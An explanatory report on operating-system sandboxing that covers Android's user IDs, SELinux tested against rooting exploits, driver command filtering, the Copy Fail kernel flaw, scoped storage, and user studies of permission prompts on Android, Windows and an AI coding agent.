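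Android 7 divided mediaserver's work among six processes. The process that reads untrusted media files, where Stagefright's bugs had been, can make only 34 of the 271 system calls on 64-bit ARM phones. Apple later made a similar split in iOS 17. In Android 8, Google also moved 20 components that control hardware out of the system server and gave each its own sandbox. An attacker who compromises one of these smaller processes needs further flaws, which may or may not be easy to find, to reach what the larger process could reach directly.

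The last weakness, which Android has only narrowed, is that several apps can share one UID. A developer can request this with the `sharedUserId` setting if the apps have the same signature. The apps can then even run in the same process, according to a copy of Android's source hosted by the e Foundation. If the photo editor's developer also published a messaging app under the same UID, the kernel couldn't keep either app out of the other's files. *Android Security Framework* (2014) notes that Android attaches permissions to the UID, so access the user meant for one app could reach the other.

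Google deprecated shared UIDs in June 2019, which CommonsWare's *Random Musings on Q Beta 4* (2019) welcomed as a surprise. In the source code, Google attributed the decision to unpredictable behavior in the package manager and promised to remove the feature in a future version. Later wording in the e Foundation's copy of the code is weaker, with only a warning that Google "may" remove it. Existing apps are hard to move because their files belong to the shared UID. Wu's *Ignore sharedUserId when package already left shared UID* (2022) makes Android remember which apps have left, because an app that returned to its old UID after a restart or an update would appear to have lost its data.

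The most powerful shared UID is the system's own. An app signed with the platform's key could request it, and phone makers had little control over which apps installed later could do so. The Android Open Source Project's *Platform-signed shared UID allowlist* describes a restriction added in Android 15. An ordinary phone now won't install such an app unless the phone's maker has listed it by name.

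## SELinux on Android, tested against real vulnerabilities

SELinux, the mandatory access control system that Android took from Linux, narrows the two main gaps that user IDs left: careless apps that expose their files, and processes that run as root. Researchers can test it by checking whether the policy lets an app reach a known vulnerability.

### How the policy decides

SELinux attaches a label to every process and to every object a process might use, such as a file or a socket (a channel for communication). A process's label includes its domain, and an object's label includes its type. The photo editor runs in a domain for untrusted apps, and the files in its private directory have the type `app_data_file`. When the editor opens a file, the kernel makes the ownership check described earlier and then looks for an SELinux rule that permits the action. A simplified rule might look like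 this:

```
allow untrusted_app app_data_file:file { open read write };
```

An SELinux rule specifies the domain, the type, the class of object and the permitted actions. The kernel blocks any action that no rule allows, even when the process runs as root.

A policy built this way can still go wrong if someone adds a rule that allows too much. To prevent this, Android's developers write "neverallow" rules. This one comes from the Android 16 policy published by the Android Open Source Project:

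```
neverallow all_untrusted_apps file_type:file link;
```

Android's SELinux policy has a neverallow rule against ordinary apps creating hard links to files, the trick that let iOS apps keep access to the contacts database. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, explains that a neverallow rule stops anyone from writing an allow rule that conflicts with it. The rule is checked when the policy is built, not while the phone is running, so the build would fail if a phone maker tried to let ordinary apps create hard links.

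Some neverallow rules exempt older apps. For instance, Android stops apps from directly running program files stored in their own directories, unless the apps were built for sufficiently old versions of Android.

Domains and types alone don't separate the editor from the bank's app, because both run in a domain for untrusted apps and have files of type `app_data_file`. SELinux can add a category to the labels, and a process can then use only files whose category matches its own. In *Security Enhanced (SE) Android* (2013), Smalley and Craig, the US National Security Agency researchers who led the effort to bring SELinux to Android, gave each app and its files a unique category.

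They tested this design against mistakes in three real apps. Skype had stored account balances, birth dates and chat logs in files that any other app could read or change. The security app Lookout had left its settings open in the same way, and the Opera Mobile browser had exposed its cache. Under the new policy, other apps couldn't open any of these files, whatever permissions the developers had set. Google was slower to adopt this part of the design, and Android had no separate rules for each app until version 9.

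### Seven rooting exploits

Smalley and Craig also tested seven published rooting exploits, which gave an ordinary app or user shell full control of a phone. Owners used them to customize their devices, but malware could use them too. The researchers had written their policy from Android's normal behavior before they read about any of the exploits, so the test shows how well a policy can stop bugs its writers don't know about.

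GingerBreak, one of the seven, attacked `vold`, a service that ran as root and managed storage cards. `vold` was meant to receive messages from the kernel but didn't check who had sent them, so an app could send a forged message that made `vold` run the attacker's program as root.

The policy stopped GingerBreak as soon as it tried to read information about the `vold` process. Smalley and Craig assumed that a determined attacker could do without this step, so they permitted it and ran the exploit again. The policy then blocked GingerBreak from creating the type of socket it needed to contact `vold`. When they permitted that, the policy blocked `vold` from running the attacker's program, and when they permitted that too, it blocked the creation of a shell that would always run as root. After they had permitted everything, GingerBreak opened a shell with UID 0, but the shell's SELinux label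 hadn't changed and gave it none of root's special powers.

The full results were:

| Exploit | Flaw it used | Result under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GingerBreak | The storage service accepted forged messages | Couldn't reach the flaw |
| Exploid | The device manager accepted forged messages | Blocked |
| Zimperlich | The zygote ignored a failed change of UID | Got UID 0 without root's powers |
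| RageAgainstTheCage | The debugging service ignored a failed change of UID | Got UID 0 without root's powers |
| KillingInTheNameOf | Apps could make shared system settings writable | Blocked |
| psneuter | Apps could make the system settings unreadable | Got UID 0 without root's powers |
| Mempodroid | A kernel bug let a root program overwrite its own memory | Got UID 0 without root's powers; blocked after a rule change |

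The original policy stopped three exploits before they gained root and made root nearly useless to the other four. The Mempodroid exploit attacked a debugging tool that couldn't do its normal job under the original policy. Smalley and Craig wrote specific rules to let the tool work, and these also blocked the exploit.

Seven out of seven is a strong result, but the set of exploits was small and the policy's own authors chose it. The exploits were also written for phones without SELinux. Smalley and Craig relaxed the rules to imitate a more careful attacker, but a real one might have looked for a different route. None of the seven exploits took over the kernel, and the researchers warned that SELinux can't stop most attacks that do.

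Such a policy was easier to write for Android than for desktop Linux. The researchers' policy had 39 domains and 1,251 allow rules, compared with 702 domains and 96,010 rules in Fedora, a desktop and server version of Linux. Fedora's policy also had 61 unconfined domains, which may do anything, while the researchers' policy had three, none for apps. Android already divided its work among separate processes, so a policy could restrict each one without breaking the rest.

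### From logging to enforcement

Android 4.3, released in July 2013, ran SELinux in permissive mode, according to a timeline by Smalley (2014). In this mode the kernel logs violations but doesn't block them, so developers can find missing rules before enforcement breaks anything. Android 4.4 began partial enforcement that October, and Android 5.0 extended it to every process a year later.

Kralevich reports that 2016 was the first year that more than half of Android devices fully enforced SELinux. Any effect on the number of infected phones should therefore have appeared gradually, while Google was also changing its app store and malware scanning.

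Kralevich quotes two sources on the attacking side about the change. A well-known developer of rooting tools found Android 5 and later "particularly annoying" and blamed the stronger SELinux policies for defeating his usual methods. Leaked CIA documents mention an implant that stopped working because the SELinux domain of the phone's radio process was too restrictive. Kralevich chose these comments for a talk about his own team's work, but they are still useful evidence because neither source had a reason to flatter Google.

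### Blocking a bug before anyone finds it

An SELinux policy can block bugs that nobody has found yet because it limits which code an app can reach. If a photo editor doesn't need some part of the kernel, the policy can deny it access to that part and any bugs in it. An antivirus program, by contrast, has to recognize an attack, and an update has to fix a bug that someone has reported.

CVE-2017-7184 tests this idea better than the DCCP flaw, because Android kernels did include the faulty code, which manages encrypted network connections. To exploit it, a process needed both the power to administer the network and permission to create a particular type of socket. Many Android processes had that power, but Kralevich searched the policy on one phone and found that only `netmgrd` had permission to create the socket.

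Even in this case, SELinux was only part of the protection. An ordinary app normally lacks the power to administer the network, so the photo editor couldn't have exploited the flaw directly even without SELinux. The policy mattered against an attacker who had already taken over a system process, because it left only one process from which they could exploit the flaw.

Google applied the same approach to the files the kernel uses to share information. Apps could previously reach about 38,000 files in the `/sys` directory, which describes the phone's hardware and drivers. Google cut that number to about 500.

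### Filtering commands to drivers

A driver is the part of the kernel that operates a piece of hardware, such as the Wi-Fi chip. Programs often control drivers through the `ioctl` system call, passing a number that identifies the command. One driver may accept hundreds of commands, including some that only engineers need. SELinux originally treated `ioctl` as a single permission, so an app that needed one command had access to all of them.

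In 2015, Jeff Vander Stoep of Google added a way for SELinux to allow individual `ioctl` commands. This mattered because, according to his *Protecting Android with more Linux kernel defenses* (2016), most reported kernel vulnerabilities on Android were in drivers, and attackers reached them through `ioctl`.

The Wi-Fi drivers show why a central list of allowed commands can be safer than checks in each driver. Vander Stoep found that every Wi-Fi bug an app could reach was in a command that should have required network administration privileges, but the drivers' developers had forgotten the check or written it incorrectly. Once the policy limited apps to a short list of safe commands, apps could no longer use the others, even if a driver's check was missing or wrong.

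Vander Stoep (2016), in *Android*, a conference talk, examined how such changes would have affected past bugs on one phone, the Nexus 6. His data on kernel bugs ran from January 2014 to April 2016 and covered every level of severity. The results apply only to bugs that an ordinary app could reach:

| Location of the bugs | Share blocked | Change that blocked them |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi driver | 100% | Apps kept 29 commands on network sockets and 8 on local sockets, down from hundreds of each |
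| GPU driver | 50% | Apps kept 16 of 36 commands |
| `debugfs`, a set of debugging files | 100% | Apps lost all access |
| `perf`, a performance-measuring tool | 100% | Android turned it off by default |

Vander Stoep gives no number of bugs for any row, so 50 percent could mean one bug out of two or twenty out of forty. He also used data on past bugs to decide which protections to build. A rule will naturally do well against the bugs that prompted it, so these figures are weaker evidence about future bugs than Smalley and Craig's test. The result in the last row shouldn't be credited to SELinux, because blocking `perf` relied on a separate kernel change.

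Kralevich's most general figure is that SELinux reduced the severity of 44 percent of kernel bugs in Android's security bulletins from January to April 2017. Again, he doesn't give the number of bugs. The figure comes from new bugs across Android, so it avoids some of the Nexus 6 study's problems, but it measures Google's judgment of how serious each bug was. Google may lower a bug's rating because only a few system processes can reach it. An attacker who takes over one of those processes can still exploit the bug, so the figure doesn't mean that SELinux prevented 44 percent of attacks.

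The same slides show reports of kernel bugs rising as Google locked down the rest of Android. Kralevich partly attributes this to researchers turning to the kernel because root had become less useful. Google was also paying them more for serious bugs, and kernel bugs tend to be serious. A policy that closes one route may send attackers to another, and a count of the bugs it blocked won't show that.

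### System calls and the media servers

Seccomp is a kernel feature that limits the system calls a process can make. The kernel checks each call's number, and sometimes simple values passed with it, against a filter, and can refuse a forbidden call or kill the process. Seccomp can't distinguish the bank's database from a photograph, because the filter can't check which file a name refers to. SELinux can, but its check usually happens after the kernel has started handling the call, so the two protections work well together.

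Google relied on both when it split up `mediaserver` after the Stagefright bugs. In a demonstration by Kralevich, the process that reads untrusted media files tried to load new code into the kernel, and the kernel immediately killed the process.

An attacker who exploits a bug usually wants to run their own code, and the SELinux rules for `mediaserver` also made that harder. Android already prevented `mediaserver` from loading code from outside the protected system files, and Android 7 stopped it from creating new executable memory. An attacker would have to build an attack from code that was already there.

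Mark Brand of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, wrote that the changes caused him "increased aggravation" while he was developing a Stagefright exploit on a test version of Android 7, and he called the results impressive. Kralevich also compared the severity of the media bugs reported in early 2017 between Android 6 and Android 7. Some were no longer security issues on Android 7, while others were just as serious as on Android 6.

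It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the sandbox. Android 7 also added checks for integer overflow, the kind of arithmetic error behind the Stagefright bugs. These checks can stop an attack before the sandbox is needed. Kralevich calls Stagefright a "successful failure" because nobody had found evidence of widespread exploitation after two years. But that record includes phones that never received Android 7, so the redesign can't fully explain it.

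### Copy Fail: one bug on two kinds of Linux

On April 29, 2026, security researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw that allows an unusually direct comparison between Android and other Linux systems. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) showed that the same 732-byte script gave an ordinary user root on Ubuntu 24.04, Amazon Linux 2023, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1 and SUSE 16. A researcher at the security company Theori had suspected a weakness in the kernel's encryption code, and the company's AI-assisted scanner found the bug in about an hour. CIRCL's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers were actively exploiting the flaw.

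The flaw involved AF_ALG, a type of socket that lets programs ask the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data. If a program passed in a file, the kernel could work directly on the copy of that file it kept in memory. A 2017 change to speed up decryption let the decryption code write to part of this copy. One algorithm used four bytes beyond the end of its output as scratch space, and an attacker could make those bytes land inside the copy. By repeating this, the attacker could rewrite the memory copy of `su`, a program that always runs as root, and then run it.

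On Android, the photo editor should fail at the first step because it can't create an AF_ALG socket. One neverallow rule in the Android 16 policy, which isn't specific to Copy Fail, bars ordinary apps from 48 classes of socket, including this one. GrapheneOS reports that only `dumpstate`, the process that prepares bug reports, may use AF_ALG. Kralevich's 2017 slides show an earlier version of the rule, which didn't list AF_ALG by name but already barred apps from many types of socket they didn't need.

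But SELinux is only one of several differences that could have protected phones. Another is the kernel version. In the message *CVE-2026-31431*, Linux kernel developer Biggers (2026) explains that the exploit didn't work on the 6.1 series because someone had removed a feature it needed, apparently by accident. Some Android-based phones use that series. For example, a user in the forum thread *"copyfail" / CVE-2026-31431 vulnerability?* reported version 6.1.145 on iodéOS, an Android-based system. A phone like that might have been safe even without SELinux.

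GrapheneOS also says that Google's standard Android kernels leave out the part of AF_ALG that contains the flaw, though a phone maker could turn it back on. It adds that Android doesn't permit programs like `su` that always run as root, so the published script would have had nothing to rewrite. GrapheneOS has an interest in the answer, and it argued from Android's rules and settings and didn't report running the exploit on a phone.

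A test on Debian, a desktop and server version of Linux, isolates SELinux's effect much better. *Copy Fail on Debian and SE Linux* (2026) describes running the exploit script on a vulnerable Debian kernel, version 6.12.74. The script produced a root shell when the user was unconfined, but when SELinux confined the user, the kernel refused to create the AF_ALG socket and the script stopped. The kernel and exploit were the same in both cases, so the policy explains the difference. Debian's SELinux policy doesn't confine logged-in users by default, so an administrator has to change it to get this protection.

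The Debian result shows that a system can have SELinux and gain little from it, and the same is true of seccomp. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* notes that the default seccomp filter in Kubernetes, software that manages containers on servers, didn't block the call that the exploit used. Containers separate programs but share the host's kernel, so Xint's *Copy Fail*, the vulnerability's website, lists services that run other people's code, including sandboxes for AI agents, among the systems that most urgently need the patch.

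Biggers thought there had been at least four flaws of this kind in AF_ALG in the past year, and only a few programs used it. Ordinary Linux systems still offered it to everyone, he explains, because removing it would have broken those programs, which Linux developers try never to do. After Copy Fail, Biggers (2026) reported that the maintainer had accepted a patch marking the interface as deprecated. Android's designers could avoid the problem by denying apps the socket before any app came to depend on it.

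GrapheneOS reports that Android's SELinux policy also blocked two similar flaws disclosed soon after Copy Fail, named Copy Fail 2 and Dirty Frag. Standard Android kernels had the vulnerable feature turned off for only two of the three flaws. If that account is correct, kernel settings can't explain why all three were blocked, and SELinux was an important barrier against at least one.

### The code that apps have to reach

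AF_ALG was easy to block because ordinary apps don't need it, but they do need the graphics processor (GPU). The photo editor uses the GPU to draw its window and apply filters, so the policy has to let it send commands to the GPU's driver, which runs inside the kernel with full privileges.

According to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025), most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU. There was an early sign of this problem in the Nexus 6 study, where filtering blocked all of the Wi-Fi bugs but only half of the GPU bugs.

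Google has since worked with the chip designer Arm to filter commands to the Mali GPU, which is in about 45 percent of Android devices. They sorted the driver's commands into three groups:

- commands that apps need for normal drawing;
- commands that developers use to measure performance;
- commands that apps on finished phones should never use, including outdated ones.

Ordinary apps can still use the drawing commands. Only developers' tools and apps marked as debuggable can use the measuring commands. The policy blocks all other commands, with some exceptions for older apps.

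Google introduced the limits gradually to avoid breaking apps. It first applied them to a few system apps and logged forbidden commands without blocking them. When it found no problems in the logs, it made the restrictions the default and let developers request exceptions. The same caution may explain why such filters didn't reach GPUs until nearly a decade after Google first tried them on selected phones. Google doesn't report how many past GPU bugs the new filter would have blocked, so its effect is harder to judge than that of the Nexus 6 filters.

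Even a perfect filter must allow the drawing commands, and any of them may contain a bug. If the photo editor exploits one and takes over the kernel, it can change the memory where SELinux keeps its rules and labels, or switch enforcement off. Smalley and Craig recognized this limit in 2013 and called for other kernel protections. According to GrapheneOS, nearly all exploit chains that commercial and government developers build for Linux-based systems still rely on memory corruption in the kernel. GrapheneOS uses memory tagging, a hardware defense similar to the one in Apple's MIE, to make those bugs harder to exploit, and expects phones will eventually have to run risky parts of the system in separate virtual machines.

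## Storage access on Android before and after scoped storage

The user IDs and SELinux rules described so far protect an app's private directory. But people keep photos, downloads and many documents in shared storage, where several apps can open them. Android calls this area external storage because it was once a removable card. Until 2019, a permission prompt was the main protection for these files. Google then introduced scoped storage, which replaced much of that protection with isolation. The change makes it possible to compare prompts and isolation within one system.

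### One permission for every shared file

Suppose a user wants to brighten one picture in a photo editor on an Android 9 phone, and the editor asks for the storage permission. The editor can't open the picture without the permission, but granting it lets the editor read and change nearly every shared file, including a tax return in the downloads folder, whenever it runs.

A legitimate editing app could show the same prompt, so agreeing was usually sensible. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), argue that prompts seem unnecessary to people who already intend to grant access, which teaches them to ignore prompts. The storage permission was also common. *FirmwareDroid* (2021) found that 33.64 percent of apps taken from Android 9 firmware had permission to write to external storage. These apps were preinstalled, so the figure doesn't show how users answered the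 prompt.

The permission also let an app attack other apps. *Man-in-the-Disk* (Makkaveev, 2018), a report for the security company Check Point, showed how a malicious app could tamper with files that other apps kept in shared storage. Xiaomi's browser, for example, downloaded its updates there and checked that the update file was genuine before installing it. A malicious app could replace the file after the check, and the browser would then install the attacker's program.

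Google Translate kept its offline language files in shared storage too. Makkaveev replaced them with malformed files that crashed the code reading them, and did the same to Google's voice search and two Yandex apps. He found these files by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many altered inputs until one makes it fail. One app crashed after 15 minutes and another after half a day. Such a crash can sometimes let an attacker run code with the crashed app's privileges, though Makkaveev demonstrated only the crashes in these four apps and reported no real victims.

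The owner who let the photo editor read files hadn't agreed to let it install software. The prompt couldn't have warned them, because the danger depended on how carelessly other apps used the same storage. VentureBeat lists developers' reasons for keeping files there as limited internal space, support for older devices, a wish to make the app look smaller, and laziness. Google told developers in its guidelines not to store program files in shared storage and to verify files before loading them as code, but some of its own apps didn't follow the guidelines, according to Check Point's *Man-in-the-Disk* announcement.

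### What an app can reach under scoped storage

Scoped storage divides shared storage by who created a file and what kind of file it is. In its Android 11 form, the photo editor has five kinds of access:

1. **Its own directory.** The editor can read and write here without asking anyone.
2. **Media it created.** The editor can save a finished picture to the shared photo collection and open it again without permission. If the owner uninstalls and reinstalls the editor, it has to ask for access to its old pictures.
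3. **Media from other apps.** The editor needs the user's permission to read these files. To change or delete them, it normally needs the user's direct consent as well.
4. **Other files.** To open a PDF or a download that it didn't create, the editor has to use the system picker.
5. **All files.** A few kinds of app, such as file managers, backup tools and antivirus programs, can ask for a special permission that covers nearly all of shared storage. The user switches it on in the settings.

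A prompt still protects the photo library, and an owner who agrees at the third level exposes every picture to the editor. But the editor can no longer read the tax return unless the owner selects it or grants all-files access.

Apps can't open some files belonging to other apps, even if the phone's owner grants permission. According to Google's *Storage updates in Android 11*, an app on Android 11 can't open another app's dedicated directory in external storage. All five of Makkaveev's examples used files in such directories, so the same attacks would fail on Android 11 when the malicious app tried to replace the file.

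Google also limited what users could select in the picker. An app built for Android 11 can't ask for all of internal storage or the entire Download folder. Otherwise, a malicious app could have asked its user to select the top folder and regained most of the access the old permission gave it.

### The rollout and developers' objections

Google introduced scoped storage in test versions of Android 10 in early 2019 and at first applied it even to apps built for older versions of Android. XDA Developers' *Google gives developers more time to upgrade their apps* reports that developers complained they had too little time to rewrite their apps, which would otherwise break on the new version.

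In a petition dated April 5, 2019, *Delay Google from implementing Scoped Storage in Android*, Jacob R asked Google to phase out the old system over two years, arguing that the change would require a great deal of time and money, that every Android file manager would disappear, and that the new programming interfaces were too immature for some apps. The petition was small, but Google was hearing similar complaints elsewhere.

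Google replied on April 25. Sharkey and Grubb (2019), in *Android Q Scoped Storage*, expected minimal effects on apps that already followed Google's advice, but accepted that some developers needed more time. By default, apps built for Android 9 or earlier would keep the old behavior. Google would require scoped storage for all apps in the next major release, whichever Android version they were built for.

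When Android 10 was released in September 2019, even apps built for it could opt out of scoped storage through the `requestLegacyExternalStorage` setting. Android 11, released in September 2020, ignored the setting only for apps that declared they were built for Android 11, which was a weaker rule than Google had announced. Apps built for Android 10 could still opt out on Android 11 phones, so enforcement depended partly on Google Play's requirement that developers keep updating the version they declare.

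The developers were largely right about how much work scoped storage would require. The Android Open Source Project's *Scoped storage* explains that Android 10 could apply the rules only when an app requested files through MediaProvider, the system component that catalogs photos and other media. Apps in scoped storage therefore couldn't open shared files by their ordinary paths, and many needed substantial code changes.

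Android 11 restored apps' ability to open files by path, using FUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program handle requests for files. When a photo editor opens a picture by its path, the kernel passes the request to MediaProvider, which can allow it, deny it or remove private details from the result. This made apps easier to adapt but slowed some of them down. In tests on a Pixel 2, reading a file from start to finish took about as long as before, but random reads and writes could take up to twice as long.

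File managers kept working because Google created the all-files permission. Android Police (2019) reported in November that Google was considering exceptions for file and backup managers, and Android Police (2020) welcomed the gentler transition planned for Android 11. However, the exception also preserved a permission much like the old one. Google Play vets apps that request it, but for apps from other sources, the main obstacle is getting the owner to change a setting.

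### Why a picker differs from a prompt

When an app shows a permission prompt, the app chooses what to ask for and the user can only agree or refuse. A picker lets the user choose which file to share. The user has to tap a picture to select it anyway, and that tap also gives the app access to it, so no separate permission prompt is needed.

Choosing individual photos also limits the harm from a mistake, since a wrong tap exposes one photo rather than the thousands that approving the wrong prompt may expose.

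The idea comes from research on capabilities, which are permissions that also identify the thing they give access to. In CapDesk, an experimental desktop, researchers called the trusted file chooser a "powerbox". Hewlett-Packard researchers later brought the powerbox to Windows XP. Their software ran programs in restricted accounts and replaced the usual "open file" window with one run by a separate process that could reach all the user's files. When the user chose a spreadsheet, the program gained access to only that spreadsheet.

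A powerbox can handle things other than files. On Sandstorm, a platform for web apps, an app can request "a calendar" but can't name a particular one. The user chooses which calendar to connect and never sees a yes-or-no security question.

Roesner and colleagues extended the idea to cameras, location and other resources. They proposed buttons that an app could display but only the operating system could control. If the photo editor included a camera button, pressing it would take one picture and give it to the editor. The editor couldn't use the camera at any other time.

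A malicious app might disguise such a button or show it just as the user is about to tap something else. To prevent this, the system would activate a button only after it had been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. It would also ignore clicks generated by the app.

Roesner and colleagues then examined 100 popular Android apps to see how often this could work. They found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, contacts and location, and 62 percent of these needed access only once or for a single session, immediately after a user action. Nine apps legitimately needed access at other times, for example to respond to an incoming text message. Buttons and pickers could therefore replace many prompts, but an app that works in the background needs some form of lasting permission.

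The researchers also classified known browser flaws that involved access to users' resources. They judged that their design would have prevented 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox, but nobody had tested the design in everyday use. It also did not stop users from trusting a malicious app or limit what an app did with data it had properly received.

### From the photo picker to a store rule

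Scoped storage still let an app ask for the entire photo library. Android 13 added a photo picker that gives an app only the pictures the user selects. Google later extended the picker to versions as old as Android 4.4 and let it show pictures stored in Google Photos. But Android Authority reports that the vast majority of apps kept using the older file picker or their own, and an app's own picker needs broad access to photos and videos.

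Developers had little reason to switch while the broader permission remained available. In October 2023, Google announced that apps on Google Play could request it only if a system picker wasn't enough for their main purpose. Between September 2024 and January 2025, Google asked developers to justify their requests or remove them. From May 28, 2025, all apps had to comply, and Google could remove those that didn't.

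Google (2025) lists photo managers and galleries as typical apps that may still need broad access. The photo editor would normally have to use the picker. But app review enforces this restriction, not the operating system. An editor from outside Google Play can still show the prompt and get access to the whole library if the user agrees. So any fall in broad photo access after 2023 can't be credited entirely to the sandbox.

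### What the change prevented

*PolyScope* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence about scoped storage. It compared the access rules on freshly installed phones and counted the ways an app could attack another program with more privileges, for example by altering a file the program uses or planting a file where the program will look for one. The researchers assumed that users approved every permission an app requested, so the results show how much isolation the rules provide when permission prompts block nothing.

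The possible attacks through shared storage fell sharply between Android 9, which didn't have scoped storage, and Android 12:

| Phone | Type of attack | Android 9 | Android 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 3a | Altering files | 308 | 187 |
| Google Pixel 3a | Planting files | 219 | 32 |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 | Altering files | 6,569 | 1,503 |
| Samsung Galaxy S20 | Planting files | 4,767 | 403 |

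The totals fell by 58 percent on the Pixel and 83 percent on the Galaxy, but not all of this was due to scoped storage. The figures for the rest of the file system, which scoped storage doesn't cover, also fell by 21 percent on the Pixel and 74 percent on the Galaxy. Samsung evidently made many other changes between the two versions.

A comparison within Android 12 is clearer because the phone and its apps stay the same. On the Pixel, one program could have planted a file for another in 187 cases. Scoped storage blocked 155 of them because the second program had no permission to open the file. On the Galaxy, it blocked 382 of 785 cases.

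Apps that still used the old storage rules caused many of the remaining problems. On the Galaxy running Android 12, 44 of these apps put 286 other programs at risk, while the 205 apps that followed the new rules put 125 at risk. Lee and colleagues calculated that moving every app to scoped storage would cut the number of apps able to attack others from 57 to 18. The number of possible attacks would fall by only 15 percent, because file managers with broad access could still carry out most of them.

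The old rules also allowed an attack much like the one on Xiaomi's browser. On its 8T phone running Android 11, OnePlus temporarily stored system updates in a hidden folder in shared storage, even though Android had a safer place for them. Lee and colleagues found that an app using the old rules could replace an update before the phone installed it. A carefully made replacement might have given the attacker root access.

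These results show that isolation removed many routes for attack, even when users approved every prompt. Lee and colleagues counted possible attacks, so the results don't show how often criminals used those routes, and some of the programs at risk might never have opened the files. They also didn't examine files that users share one at a time through a picker.

There is less evidence about theft of the owner's own files. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025), a study of apps used to spy on partners and family members, expects scoped storage to keep such apps from accessing some files saved by social media apps. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) calls the change a significant improvement in privacy. Neither claim is a measurement of harm before and after the change. There also seem to be no reliable figures for how many apps broke or how many now request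 all-files access.

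## Experiments and usage data on permission prompts

When Lee and colleagues counted the attacks blocked by scoped storage, they assumed that users approve every permission an app requests. Studies of Android, Windows and AI coding agents suggest that this assumption is pessimistic but close to correct for routine prompts. However, people refuse some kinds of prompts fairly often, and those exceptions help show when asking is worthwhile.

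### Android's permission list

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions on a page shown once, just before installation. The phone's owner could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether this page helped people, using an online survey of 308 Android users and interviews with 25 others.

In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched the interviewees install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security. Of the 24 people they counted, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who ignored the list said they used to read it. They may have given up because about 90 percent of apps showed such warnings.

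Few people understood the list either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. Just over half the answers included at least one correct choice.

Android's wording caused some of the mistakes. It listed the permission to make calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app make calls. Even the researchers had the wrong answer to the camera question at first. They corrected it after discovering that any app could see and delete photos without permission.

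Felt and colleagues also asked the interviewees whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. To rule out that an app could send texts, a person had to know that Android had a separate permission for it and notice that this permission was missing from the app's list.

Still, five of the 25 interviewees could describe apps they had decided not to install because of permissions, although two of the five understood the permissions very poorly. People can also overlook permissions and still object to what apps do. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) recorded how apps used protected resources on 36 people's phones, and at least 80 percent of those people would have liked to prevent at least one request.

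### Prompts at the moment of use

Android 6 began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was running. The photo editor, for example, might ask for the camera when its user taps the camera button. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, studied how people answered such prompts on their own phones. Their research app ran for 30 days on the phones of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions and recorded about 36,000 decisions.

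The participants refused 16.7 percent of requests. They refused 30 percent of microphone requests but only 12 percent of storage requests, even though the storage permission then exposed nearly every shared file. The refusal rate ranged from 12 percent in the United States to 33 percent in the small Hong Kong group.

Participants refused unexpected requests more than twice as often as expected ones (26.9 percent versus 12.2 percent). They said whether they had expected a request only after deciding on it, so a refusal might have influenced their answer. But the result fits the reasons they gave. Many said they refused because they didn't use the feature or thought the app shouldn't need the permission.

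Users refused 7.1 percent of permission requests when the app explained them, compared with 15.4 percent when it didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for differences between people, apps and permissions. Explanations therefore help honest developers, but malicious developers can write convincing ones too. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of the explanations gave the wrong purpose.

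The study can't show how many decisions were right, because a person who refuses a sixth of all requests may be refusing harmless apps and approving dangerous ones. To measure accuracy, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous, as they did in the experiments on AI agents described below.

### User Account Control

Approving a Windows prompt grants much more power. Johansson describes UAC as Microsoft's second attempt to get people to work with a standard user's rights. Windows had offered standard accounts since Windows NT 3.1, but he thought using one before Vista often ranged "from painful to useless".

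At a Windows User Account Control (UAC) prompt, someone with a standard account has to enter an administrator's password, while someone with an administrator account normally just clicks a button. The prompt names the program and requests permission for it to make changes to the computer, but doesn't list the changes. Someone installing a photo editor can't tell from the prompt whether approval will install only the editor or also a hidden driver.

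Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) found that most participants neither understood Windows User Account Control (UAC) prompts nor considered them carefully. Another paper by Motiee and colleagues from the same year reported on 45 people, all of whom used administrator accounts. It found that 69 percent didn't apply UAC correctly, and 91 percent were unaware of the benefits of a standard account or the risks of an administrator account. This evidence is more limited than that from the Android field study because it comes from a small user study and interviews, not from thousands of everyday responses to prompts.

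Careless clicking at prompts concerns only part of User Account Control (UAC). Microsoft's *User Account Control in Windows 7 Best Practices* calls the prompt the most visible part of a system that also provides Protected Mode in Internet Explorer and file virtualization. Protected Mode runs the browser with fewer rights, and virtualization redirects an old program's changes away from protected system files. Neither requires the user to answer a prompt, so UAC may still have been useful even when people clicked carelessly.

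### Approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent requests permission far more often than a phone does. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for software developers, can request approval before each command it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. Its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent.

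If nearly all commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. How often users arrange to skip the prompts is more telling. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

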